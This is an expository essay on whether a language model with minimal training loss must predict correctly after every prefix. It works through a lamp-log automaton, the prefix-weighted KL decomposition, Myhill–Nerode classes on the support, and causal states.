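# Optimal prediction on the training distribution and correct prediction after every prefix

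## Prefixes, prediction loss and world states

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. Developers train one by running a neural network over a very large body of text and adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts that text well. Training does not refer to the people, places or machines that the text is about, but many researchers think that a good predictor ends up with a model of them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this suggestion. For example, what can come next in the record of a chess game depends on where the pieces stand, so a program that always gets the next move right would seem to need to represent the position. Whether this reasoning works depends on which cases "always" covers, and specifying them requires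 a few definitions.

### Tokens, prefixes and the text source

Language models handle text in units called tokens, usually fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. A prefix is the sequence of tokens seen so far, and a continuation is any sequence that may follow it. A predictor, written q, is a function that gives a probability distribution over the next token after every prefix, including prefixes that nobody would ever write. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning*, likewise define a language model as a total function on finite strings. A network returns a distribution even when the string it is given would never occur in practice.

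Most of what follows uses a small example, in which someone keeps a log about a lamp that is initially off. The token s records switching the lamp on or off, w records waiting, and l records looking at the lamp. After each l, the keeper must write the true report, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. The digits appear nowhere else. For example, "wsl1sl0" is a proper log, but "sl0" contains a false report because the lamp is on after the first switch.

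The lamp is on exactly when the number of s tokens so far is odd. This is a version of a standard textbook machine, also used in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026), in which one symbol keeps the current state and another flips it. It is also closely related to the flip-flop language that Liu, Ash and colleagues built to test neural networks in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). Strings in that language consist of instructions to write, ignore or read a bit, and every read must return the bit most recently written. A predictor there needs only the latest write, whereas a predictor of the lamp log that misses one s gets every later report wrong until it misses another.

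Under the rules of the lamp, the keeper may choose s, w or l whenever no report is due. The keeper's behaviour is the rule for making this choice. Suppose the keeper picks w half the time and s and l a quarter of the time each, and that every log ends after a hundred tokens. The rules and the behaviour then determine a text source p, the probability distribution from which the text is drawn. Liu and colleagues build their flip-flop data in the same way, with fixed rules for what a read must return and adjustable frequencies for the three instructions.

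The prefix weight p(x) is the probability that a text from the source begins with x. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) define it as the sum of the probabilities of all strings that begin with x. For the lamp, it is easier to multiply the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it, so "sl1" has weight 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16, and "sl0" has weight zero. The support of the source is the set of prefixes with weight above zero. Full support is the assumption that this set contains every possible prefix. This keeper's source lacks full support because false logs never occur, but its support includes every valid prefix up to the hundredth token. For natural language, Aboulalaâ takes the view that an ungrammatical sequence has a small but nonzero probability.

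### The source and the training set

Developers have only a finite training set, not the source itself. Theory treats this set as independent draws from p. Aboulalaâ complains that accounts of machine learning often use the same letter for the distribution of the language, the distribution of the corpus and the fitted model. This confusion is harmful here because a prefix can be missing from the training set for two very different reasons.

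The training set has its own next-token frequencies. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) computes them by dividing the number of times a given token follows the prefix by the number of times the prefix occurs. Take the prefix "wws", which has weight 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16 under the keeper described above. A training set of twenty logs has about a 27% chance of containing no log that begins this way. The ratio is then zero over zero, although the source produces the prefix regularly. A larger training set would fix this, but no amount of data would supply an example of a prefix whose weight is zero.

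Real training sets contain a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a model that copied their frequencies would give every new text probability zero. Networks do better because they represent similar prefixes in similar ways, so what they learn about continuing one prefix carries over to others. The formal question is simpler if we ignore how well they generalise and assume the predictor has as much data as it can use, so that its expected loss over p itself is as low as possible.

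### Log loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence

Log loss scores a prediction by the probability it gave to the token that came next. If q gave that token probability r, the loss is −log₂ r bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. The probabilities q gave to other tokens don't affect the loss. The expected loss is lowest only when q equals the true distribution. Aboulalaâ notes that log loss is essentially the only scoring rule with both properties.

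At one moment when no report is due, the keeper's probabilities are 1/2 for w and 1/4 each for s and l. A predictor swaps the probabilities of w and s, giving 1/2 to s and 1/4 each to w and l.

| Next token | Source p | Predictor q | Loss if p is the prediction | Loss if q is the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| s | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| l | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
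| Expected | | | 1.5 bits | 1.75 bits |

Even a perfect predictor loses 1.5 bits here on average, because the keeper's choice is random. This unavoidable part is the entropy of the source. The remaining 0.25 bits are the excess loss, the amount by which a predictor's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. Its general formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)],

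where the sum runs over the possible tokens a. For the table it gives 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 0 = 0.25. In coding terms, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* uses to motivate the formula, these are the extra bits one spends on average by compressing text from p with a code designed for q.

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, because it is infinite if q gives probability zero to a token that the source produces, while a token that the source never produces adds nothing to the sum. Giving such a token probability raises the divergence only by leaving less for the tokens that do occur.

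The same identity holds for whole texts. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a proposition that expected loss equals the divergence plus the entropy of the source, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the expected loss weights each prefix by how often the source produces it.

These formulas contain only probabilities of text. Aboulalaâ points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world, and that a high probability means a sentence is typical, not that it is correct. In ordinary text, a false sentence can be typical because people repeat a popular mistake. The lamp's keeper never lies, so any failure in this example must have another cause.

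### Finite automata and world states

A world state is a condition of the system that the text records, and it determines what can truthfully follow. For simple systems, a deterministic finite automaton describes these states exactly. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of symbols, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a list of accepting states. Vafa and colleagues use a special case with a single reject state, which no symbol leads out of, and in which all other states accept. A sequence is valid if it does not end in the reject state.

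The automaton for the lamp log has four states besides the reject state, which the table shows as a dash. Two represent the lamp being off and the lamp being on when no report is due. The other two represent the keeper having just looked, when a report is due.

| State | s | w | l | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (start) | On | Off | Off, report due | – | – |
| On | Off | On | On, report due | – | – |
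| Off, report due | – | – | – | Off | – |
| On, report due | – | – | – | – | On |

A larger automaton for the same log could have separate states for "s" and "sss" because the lamp has changed more often in the second case, but that difference doesn't affect what may follow. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, characterizes the differences that do. Two prefixes x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, xz is valid exactly when yz is valid. A finite automaton for the valid sequences exists if and only if this relation has finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. In that automaton, two prefixes therefore lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. Any two distinct states have a distinguishing continuation, which is possible from one but not the other.

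The empty prefix leaves the lamp off, and the prefix "s" leaves it on. The valid next tokens are s, w and l in both cases, so they don't distinguish the two prefixes. The continuation "l1" does, because it is valid after "s" but invalid at the start. The reverse holds for "l0". *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) recalls the standard result that distinguishing two states of an automaton with n states never takes a continuation longer than n − 1 symbols. The lamp automaton has five states, counting the reject state, so the bound is four, but two tokens are enough here.

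In larger worlds, different states can be much harder to tell apart. Vafa and colleagues describe a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into columns until the board is full, and a move is invalid only if its column is full. For one pair of boards they show, the shortest sequence that distinguishes them has four moves, but roughly 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are valid from both boards and so do not distinguish them.

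Finite automata exclude worlds with unlimited memory and worlds where chance decides what happens. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to automata as the main limitation of their work. For the present question, this restriction is mostly an advantage, because it makes the true state indisputable.

### Two standards of correctness after a prefix

One way to define a correct prediction after the prefix x is by comparison with the source. The source's conditional probability for a next token a is p(xa)/p(x), the weight of the longer prefix divided by the weight of the shorter one. A predictor q meets the source standard after x if it gives every token exactly that probability. The division requires p(x) to be above zero, and *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) attaches the same condition when it defines the distribution over completions of a prefix. *Formal Aspects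 of Language Modeling* covers the case of zero weight within a proof, where the later conditional probabilities can be "arbitrarily defined" because the string has probability zero whatever they are. Carrasco and colleagues put all such prefixes into a single class of undefined strings.

If the lamp works as before but a new keeper never looks while it is on, the prefix "sl" has weight zero. The source's conditional distribution after that prefix is then undefined (zero over zero), so q has nothing to match. But the lamp would be on at that point, so if anyone did look, the true report would be 1.

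Under the other answer, the world standard, q must give probability after x only to tokens that can truly follow from the state that x leads to. After "sl", it must put all the probability on 1. When no report is due, q may divide the probability among s, w and l in any way, since the lamp has no bearing on what its keeper chooses to do. The world standard applies after every valid prefix, including those of weight zero. A prefix that is already false, such as "l1" at the start of a log, leads to no state of the lamp, and neither standard covers it.

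Vafa and colleagues use a stricter version, exact next-token prediction, which requires q to give some probability to every valid token and none to invalid ones. They prove that a model satisfies this after every valid prefix if and only if it recovers the automaton, meaning that from each state it can generate all the valid continuations and no others. (Trained networks rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice Vafa and colleagues count only probabilities above a small threshold.) A perfect copy of the keeper who never looks while the lamp is on fails this stricter test without making a false report, because it gives the valid token l probability zero after "s", as the keeper does. The looser version counts only false reports, so it suits the question of whether q is right about the lamp.

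Training directly for the world standard would be easy if the data had the right labels. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (2025) studies learners that receive, for each prefix of a valid string, a list of all the symbols that could validly come next. Ordinary text contains only the token that actually came next.

If the source is truthful, a predictor that matches it on the support also satisfies the world standard there, because every token the source writes after a prefix x with p(x) above zero can truly follow x. This inference doesn't apply off the support. But the argument that prediction requires a world model depends on the world standard there too, because under the second keeper a predictor would have to report the lamp as on only after "sl", a prefix of weight zero. A predictor merges the two lamp states if it gives the same predictions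 for all continuations after "s" as at the start, and any such predictor must violate the world standard after "l" or after "sl". The question is then whether a predictor that reaches the lowest expected loss the source permits must also predict correctly after every prefix.

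## How the training loss weights each prefix

Every prefix the source produces contributes to the expected loss. The chain rule of probability separates these contributions and largely explains how the loss weights each prefix.

### The loss as a sum over prefixes

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The end of the text counts as a token too, so the rule covers texts of any length. If we apply it to both the source p and the predictor q, the log ratio for a text t becomes a sum over positions:

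log₂ [p(t) / q(t)] = Σᵢ log₂ [p(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) / q(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)].

Averaged over texts from the source, the left side is D(p‖q), the excess loss per text. On the right, a prefix x contributes only when the text begins with x, which happens with probability p(x). The next token is then a with probability p(a|x), so the average contribution in those cases is the divergence between the two next-token distributions after x. Therefore

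D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · D(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)).

Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, prove this identity for any two language models whose expected loss is finite. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use it to estimate the divergence by sampling texts from one model and adding up the exact next-token divergences along each text.

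As Malagutti and colleagues point out, the weights p(x) do not add up to one, because every text begins with many prefixes. In a lamp log, the predictor must guess the next token after one prefix of each length from 0 to 99, so the weights of those prefixes total 100.

Under the first keeper, swapping the probabilities of w and s adds 0.25 bits of loss each time. If a predictor makes this mistake only after "wws", which has weight 1/16, its excess loss is 1/64 of a bit per log. If it makes the mistake only after "sssss", which has weight 1/1024, its excess loss is 1/4096 of a bit per log.

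The same sum describes a finite training set, with observed frequencies in place of p. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, writes the training loss as a sum over the distinct contexts in the data, each weighted by how often it occurs. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) proves that, for a loss that restricts the model to a list of allowed tokens, the excess is zero exactly when the predictions match the observed frequencies at every observed prefix, regardless of what the model predicts at other prefixes.

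### Prefixes of weight zero

If p(x) is zero, x adds nothing to the sum, whatever q predicts after it and however much data there is. For example, the second keeper never looks while the lamp is on. Two predictors can both match this keeper on the support, even if one puts all its probability on 1 after "sl" and the other puts all of it on 0. Both have an excess loss of exactly zero, although the second is wrong about the lamp. Cundy and Ermon (2023) make the general point in *SequenceMatch* that this training objective leaves a model's behaviour outside the data distribution "essentially undetermined".

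These two predictors also generate the same texts. Both give l probability zero after "s", so neither generates "sl", and they differ only when someone else supplies that prefix. *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) calls this functional non-identifiability, meaning that the distribution over texts does not determine all of the next-token distributions.

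With full support, the exact minimiser is unique. Every weight is then positive and no divergence is negative, so the sum is zero only if q agrees with p after every prefix.

The argument about the lamp doesn't need full support. The first keeper's source gives positive weight to every valid prefix up to the hundredth token, so a predictor with zero excess loss meets the world standard after each of them. Literal full support would do harm, because false logs would also have positive weight. The keeper would then sometimes write false reports, and the best predictor would reproduce them at the same rate.

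Neural networks have this problem even though they never output a probability of zero. A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Exponentials are positive, so every token has some probability after every prefix, and the model's own distribution over texts has full support. But the loss weights each prefix x by its probability under the source, p(x), not under the model, q(x). Suppose a network trained on the second keeper gives l a probability of 0.001 after "s". This adds about 0.0014 bits to the loss whenever the source produces "s" followed by a different token, but the network's predictions after "sl" still add nothing.

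Because softmax gives every token a positive probability, a network with finite parameters cannot reach the lowest loss exactly if the data rules out some token after some context. Thrampoulidis shows that for linear models the loss can still approach this limit as the parameters grow, provided the data meets certain conditions.

### Small weights and small excess loss

If natural language has full support, as Aboulalaâ's view implies, the exact minimiser is unique, but training only brings a model near the minimum. Let e be its excess loss per text. No term of the sum can exceed the total, so

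D(p(·|x) ‖ q(·|x)) ≤ e / p(x).

For a single prefix, this is the best possible bound without further assumptions, since a predictor could make its entire error there.

Suppose a predictor q of the first keeper's logs has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per log. The prefix "sl" has weight 1/16, so the divergence there is at most 0.16 bits. The true report is certain after this prefix, so the divergence equals the loss on that report, and q must give it a probability of at least 0.89. After ten switches and a look, the weight is about one in four million and the bound is about 42,000 bits, so q can give the true report almost any probability above zero.

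A prefix's weight never rises as the prefix gets longer. If texts can be arbitrarily long, weights get arbitrarily close to zero, so no positive e bounds the error after every prefix. The lamp logs stop at a hundred tokens, so a small enough e would work for them. But a prefix of 98 switches and then a look has weight 4⁻⁹⁹, so keeping the divergence there below one bit would require an excess loss below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶⁰ bits.

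Ordinary text reaches weights like this quickly. Loss is measured here in nats, which use the natural logarithm; one nat is about 1.44 bits. If even a perfect predictor loses 3 nats per token on average, a typical prefix of 100 tokens has a weight near exp(−300), or about 10⁻¹³⁰. This follows from a version of the law of large numbers. According to *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), the average loss per token on a long text that a model generates is, with high probability, close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions. A weight this small is therefore normal for a prefix of this length. Even with an excess loss of only a billionth of a nat, the upper bound on the divergence after any one of these prefixes would be above 10¹²⁰ nats.

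A systematic error, however, adds little to the loss only if the whole set of prefixes where it occurs is rare. The inequality also holds for a set of prefixes, where the average divergence, weighted by p, is at most e divided by the set's total weight. A predictor that reported the wrong lamp state after every look would have a high loss, because prefixes that end in a look are common as a group, even though each long one is extremely rare.

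### What a low loss does guarantee

The expected divergence at a random position in a text of n tokens drawn from the source is e/n. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with mean m is at least t with probability at most m/t, so the divergence is t or more at no more than a fraction e/(nt) of positions. If the excess per token, e/n, is 0.01 bits, at most 1% of positions have a divergence of one bit or more. This is a strong guarantee for prefixes sampled at the frequencies with which the source produces them.

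*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the guarantee from the next token to the next k tokens. In the paper, a distinguisher is a yes-or-no test applied to a prefix and the k tokens after it. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes on the model's continuations and how often it does on the source's, averaged over prefixes from the source. The advantage is at most √(ke/2n), with e in nats. For the lamp, one such test outputs yes if the next k tokens include a false report. The source never writes a false report, so the advantage is the rate at which the model's continuations include one. With k = 10 and an excess of 0.001 nats per token, that rate is at most about 7%.

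Cao and Vempala also prove that minimising next-token loss can produce such a model. For recurrent networks, trying only two model sizes is enough, with probability at least 0.9, to find a model that no distinguisher of bounded size can tell from the source with an advantage above a chosen margin. The main idea is that anyone with a successful distinguisher could use it to reweight the model's continuations and lower the loss, so if a slightly larger network barely improves the loss, no such distinguisher can exist. But a test that outputs yes only after "sl" has zero advantage under the second keeper, since the source never supplies that prefix.

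For whole responses, the average can hide a few very large errors. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. They prove that the source produces such a response with probability at most e/(ln N − 1), where e is the excess loss per response in nats and N is above about 2.72. With an excess of one nat, the bound allows up to 17% of responses to be at least a thousand times less probable under the model than under the source. The bound can be pessimistic. In their experiments with a graph reasoning task, the excess loss after training grew in proportion to response length, but the share of badly underestimated responses did not.

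A guarantee about the source carries over to other prefixes only to the extent that the source covers them. If people supply prefixes from a distribution that gives no prefix more than C times its weight under p, the average divergence is at most C times its value under p. If they supply a prefix that has zero weight under p, no finite C is large enough. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the training distribution already includes good responses to the tasks they study, and think good coverage is unlikely otherwise.

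### A near-perfect predictor that fails at in-context learning

Reizinger and colleagues extend non-identifiability to models whose loss is nearly optimal. They call a property of distributions ε-non-identifiable if some distribution p has it while some distribution q with D(p‖q) ≤ ε lacks it. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prefix without changing the model's parameters.

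The setting comes from a 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues. The source draws a hidden concept, such as the link between people and their nationalities, then generates text from a hidden Markov model for that concept, which moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. A prompt consists of n examples of one concept, separated by a special token, followed by a final input without its answer. For nationalities, the examples might be "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", then another name and "was". Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the most probable next token under p is the right answer once n is large enough.

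Reizinger and colleagues prove that for every ε above zero and every sufficiently large n, there is a predictor within ε of p whose most probable answer is wrong after complete prompts with n examples. The predictor matches p everywhere else. After those prompts, it sets the probabilities of p's two most probable tokens close to their average, with the wrong token slightly above the right answer. The right answer keeps at least about half its probability under p, so the change adds at most about one bit of loss per prompt.

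Prompts of this form are rare because each needs separators at n fixed places. By assumption, the chance of moving to a separator at any step is below some constant c < 1 for almost every concept, so all these prompts together have a weight of at most cⁿ. The excess loss is then at most about cⁿ bits. If c is 1/2, it falls below a millionth of a bit with twenty examples.

The prefix decomposition shows that a predictor could fail more drastically than the one in the proof, for example by giving the right answer a probability of one in a million after these prompts. This would increase the loss by at most about twenty bits per prompt, and the total increase would still shrink towards zero as n grows. A single predictor could also fail for every n above some threshold, because the increases for successive values of n form a geometric series with a small sum.

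How much this matters for real models depends partly on the assumption about separators. If ordinary text often contained long lists of worked examples, failing on all of them would raise the loss substantially. A more general limitation is that ε-non-identifiability concerns which predictors exist, not which ones training is likely to find. Any property that depends only on a rare enough set of prefixes satisfies the definition. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that trained models do learn in context, even smaller ones whose loss is only near the optimum, and they attribute this to inductive bias. They also trained networks on a small formal language and found that networks with nearly equal losses behaved very differently after prefixes of weight zero. Their result therefore shows that a low loss cannot by itself explain why language models succeed at in-context learning, but it doesn't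 predict that they will fail.

### Similar predictions from different representations

The argument that prediction requires a world model is also about what happens inside the predictor. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their internal representations are similar.

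Nielsen and colleagues study models that, like many language models, compute one vector for the input and one for each possible output, and apply softmax to the products of these vectors. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, an earlier theorem implies that their input vectors are the same up to an invertible linear transformation, provided the vectors of at least one model span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues show that nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee this. They build a second model from the first by exchanging the output vectors among the tokens and moving the input vectors so that each input's most probable token stays the same. They then lengthen the output vectors in both models. Both models put more and more probability on the same token, so the divergence between them tends to zero, but the input vectors stay fixed and no linear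 transformation turns one set into the other.

The two models disagree about the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens, which have almost no weight in the divergence. This construction works even if every input is common. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, some of which performed about equally well but had quite different representations. The researchers also define another distance, based on log probabilities, and prove that closeness under it does imply similar representations.

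Two representations can differ in this sense and still carry the same information, because a nonlinear transformation may map one to the other. The theorem therefore shows only that low loss doesn't determine the form of a near-optimal predictor's representations, not that the predictor lacks a world model.

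## Which world states a predictor can merge at no cost

A predictor that is right after every valid prefix cannot merge any two world states. If it only has to be right on prefixes in the support of the training distribution, it can merge some states without raising the loss. Which states it can merge depends as much on the people who write the text as on the world they write about.

### Correct prediction after every valid prefix

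The strong result is Proposition 2.3, in which Vafa and colleagues show that a model predicts next tokens exactly if and only if it recovers the automaton. Exact prediction concerns single tokens and recovery concerns whole continuations, but both must hold for every state and after every prefix that leads to it.

One half of the proof is immediate, because a single token is a continuation of length one. For the other half, take a valid prefix and a continuation of several tokens. If the continuation is valid, the prefix stays valid as each token of the continuation is added. Exact next-token prediction therefore gives every token positive probability, so the predictor can generate the whole continuation. If the continuation is invalid, it has a first invalid token. Everything before it is valid, so the predictor gives that token probability zero and cannot generate the continuation.

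The predictor then cannot merge the two states, because it can generate a distinguishing continuation after a prefix that leads to one state but not after a prefix that leads to the other.

The second half of the proof repeatedly applies its assumption to longer prefixes, which the source may never produce. For example, generating "l1" after "s" requires a correct prediction after "sl", but the prefix "sl" has weight zero if the keeper never looks while the lamp is on.

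### The Nerode relation on the support

The Myhill–Nerode relation compares two prefixes by every possible continuation. To find out what an optimal predictor has to keep apart, we need a version that compares them only by what the source produces. Carrasco and colleagues define one for language models that give some tokens probability zero. Two prefixes x and y of positive weight are equivalent if, for every continuation z,

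p(xz) / p(x) = p(yz) / p(y),

so that z is equally probable after both. The prefixes of weight zero form the class of undefined strings.

Carrasco and colleagues prove that a simpler test is enough. It compares the next-token distributions after xz and yz, but only for continuations z that can occur after both x and y. The test also detects when a continuation can occur after x but never after y. Such a continuation has a first token whose probability is positive after x and zero after y, given the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens can occur after both x and y, so the test compares the two distributions at that point and finds the difference.

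The relation determines which prefixes of positive weight a predictor can merge without excess loss. A predictor with zero excess loss matches the source after every such prefix, so it can give two of them the same predictions for all continuations only if they are equivalent. It can also merge all equivalent prefixes at once by keeping one state per class and, when a token arrives, moving to the class of the longer prefix. This is consistent because equivalent prefixes stay equivalent when the same token follows both. Carrasco and colleagues show that the resulting automaton is the smallest one that preserves the relation. If a prefix has weight zero, the predictor can merge it with any other prefix, because all extensions of a zero-weight prefix also have weight zero.

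The source alone determines these classes, so they are the same for every optimal predictor. It does not determine which class comes next after a token that never occurs in the current class. By convention, Carrasco and colleagues send all such tokens to the class of undefined strings. In one of their examples, two states give identical predictions for as long as the token a repeats, but would lead to different predictions after b, which has probability zero in both. The relation on the support merges these states. The relation studied in *Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) keeps them separate because it compares a model's predictions after every string.

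Engineers use the same freedom to simplify circuits. Larrauri and Bloem (2021), in *Minimization and Synthesis of the Tail in Sequential Compositions of Mealy Machines*, consider two machines in which the head's outputs are the tail's inputs. A smaller tail can replace the original if it gives the same outputs for every sequence the head can emit, even if the two tails differ on other inputs. Here, though, there may be more than one best way to merge states. Larrauri and Bloem call two states compatible if their outputs agree on all inputs defined for both, and this relation is not always transitive.

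Text would have the same problem if the loss counted only reports. Suppose a look shows 1 in state A and 0 in state C, and nobody ever looks in state B or afterwards. A predictor could then merge B with A or with C, but not with both. But ordinary log loss also scores predictions of the keeper's choices, and the absence of looks distinguishes B from both A and C.

Uniqueness also depends on exact equality. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine point out that similarity within a tolerance isn't transitive either. With a tolerance of 0.15, a probability of 0.5 is close to both 0.4 and 0.6, which are not close to each other.

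### Two ways to merge the lamp states

In the lamp example, the logs are infinitely long, because otherwise prefixes of different lengths would differ in how much of the log remains.

A predictor can merge "off" and "on" with no excess loss if the lamp is never on. Suppose a keeper never switches the lamp, but waits two thirds of the time and looks one third of the time. Every report is then 0. A predictor can treat "s" as if it were "w" and predict 0 after every look. Its prediction after "sl" is wrong, but its excess loss is zero because this keeper never writes "sl".

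The other way works even if the lamp is often on. Suppose a keeper behaves like the original one until the first switch, then never looks again and chooses w two thirds of the time and s one third. The prefix "sw" leaves the lamp on and has weight 1/6, while "ss" leaves it off and has weight 1/12. The continuations "l1" and "l0" would distinguish them, but this keeper writes neither. Every continuation the keeper writes is equally probable after both prefixes, so an optimal predictor can merge them. It will then make the same prediction after "swl" as after "ssl", and the prediction must violate the world standard in at least one of those cases.

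This predictor still has to track whether a switch has happened, because the looks stop at that point. The prefixes "ww" and "ss" therefore belong to different classes, even though both leave the lamp off. The classes on the support merge "on" and "off" after the first switch, but they also separate "off" before that switch from "off" after it, so they are not simply a coarser version of the world states.

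By contrast, a keeper who never looks while the lamp is on reveals the lamp's state through their choices, since looks follow "w" a quarter of the time and never follow "s". Suppose that while the lamp is on, this keeper waits two thirds of the time and switches one third of the time. A predictor that used the probabilities for "off" in both states would lose log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits, at each of these choices. An optimal predictor must therefore distinguish the two states, even if it is wrong about what a look would show.

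The table counts the classes of positive weight for each keeper and gives two pairs of prefixes as examples.

| Keeper | Classes | Free to merge "w" (off) and "s" (on)? | Free to merge "ss" (off) and "sw" (on)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks in either state | 4 | No | No |
| Never looks while the lamp is on | 3 | No | No |
| Never switches | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Never looks after the first switch | 3 | No | Yes |

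Where merging adds no loss, a predictor that merges the states and one that tracks the lamp correctly throughout both have zero excess loss. Which one training produces therefore depends on inductive bias.

### The world and the behaviour

All four keepers have the same lamp and differ only in their behaviour. If the behaviour gives every valid move a positive probability after every valid prefix, a predictor cannot merge any two distinct states without predicting worse on the training distribution. Every valid prefix then has positive weight, since its weight is a product of positive numbers. A continuation that distinguishes two states therefore has positive probability after prefixes that lead to one of them and, because the source is truthful, probability zero after prefixes that lead to the other.

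When behaviour is more selective, a predictor can sometimes merge two prefixes that lead to different states without predicting any worse. It can do so if no continuation that would distinguish the states occurs after either prefix and the behaviour from then on is the same. The second condition is needed even when the first holds. Suppose a keeper never looks but tends to leave the lamp alone for longer when it is on. The log then contains no reports, but a predictor must still track whether the number of switches is odd or even to predict how long the keeper will wait.

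Vafa and colleagues built several datasets from the street map of Manhattan, and the behaviour in them varies widely even though the streets are the same. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and the directions of travel. Some datasets contain shortest or nearly shortest routes, and another contains random walks, which include many inefficient turns. If the data contain a single shortest route for each pair of endpoints, the rest of any trip is a fixed list of directions, and two cars with the same remaining list belong to the same class even if they are in different neighbourhoods. An optimal predictor can merge their positions, although a detour would soon lead them to intersections with different exits. The predictor still has to work out the list from the origin and destination, which takes considerable information about the streets.

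*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this distinction. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the record the two produce together. A lamp log is a joint record, with the keeper's moves as actions and the reports as observations. The environment model separates two histories if some future series of actions would lead to different observations, even one this agent never takes. A model of the lamp itself therefore keeps "on" and "off" as separate states for all four keepers.

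Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which compares only continuations that the actual interaction supports. Everything else goes to an added sink state, much as Carrasco and colleagues use a class of undefined strings. They prove that the state of the joint model determines the state of this restricted model, apart from the sink. An optimal predictor of the record must therefore carry all the information about the world that the agent's behaviour can reveal. The state of the joint model does not, in general, determine the state of the unrestricted model.

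The unrestricted environment model can have infinitely many states even when the joint model has finitely many. In an example from the same paper, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit to a fair coin flip and the other holds it fixed, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If readings are wrong 10% of the time, one reading of 1 after a reset makes it 90% probable that the bit is 1. A second raises this to 98.8% and a third to 99.9%. With longer holds, the agent's belief can take infinitely many values, each giving different predictions, so the unrestricted environment model has infinitely many states. But a simple controller that always resets the bit after one or two holds gets at most three readings of the same bit. The belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s, so it can take at most seven values, and the joint model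 is finite. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact model learned from records of such an agent need not represent what the environment would do under other actions.

When behaviour is more varied, a predictor can merge fewer states without predicting worse. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) considers a fixed family of controllers with limited memory and merges the histories that none of them can distinguish. The result is the unique smallest abstraction for that family, and enlarging the family can split its classes but never merge them. Text by many writers similarly helps keep states separate, because the support of a mixed source is the union of the writers' supports. If one keeper in a thousand goes on looking after the first switch, merging "sw" and "ss" makes prediction worse, though possibly only slightly.

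### Causal states

Physicists who study random processes have defined similar classes, called causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, define a causal state as a set of pasts that have the same distribution over futures. Their pasts are infinitely long, and they assume that the process's statistics do not change over time. The equivalence classes on the support are the counterpart for texts that have a beginning. Despite the name, a causal state summarises only what the past predicts when the process runs normally, not what would happen if someone intervened, for example by looking at a lamp that the keeper would have left unobserved.

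Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the future as well as the entire past does. They measure the complexity of a set of states by its entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the current state. They show that no equally good predictor has lower complexity than the causal states, and that any equally good predictor with the same complexity must have the same states, except on a set of pasts with probability zero.

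The proof compares the causal states with rival ways of grouping pasts. If a rival state combines pasts that have different distributions over futures, its prediction is a weighted average of those distributions. The entropy of an average is higher than the average of the entropies unless the distributions are the same, so the rival predicts less well. A past with probability zero has no weight in this average, so including it changes nothing. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that even a minimal and optimal rival may disagree with the causal states about such pasts. The claim in *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* that any other optimal predictor is really a disguised version of the causal states is therefore right only about pasts with positive probability.

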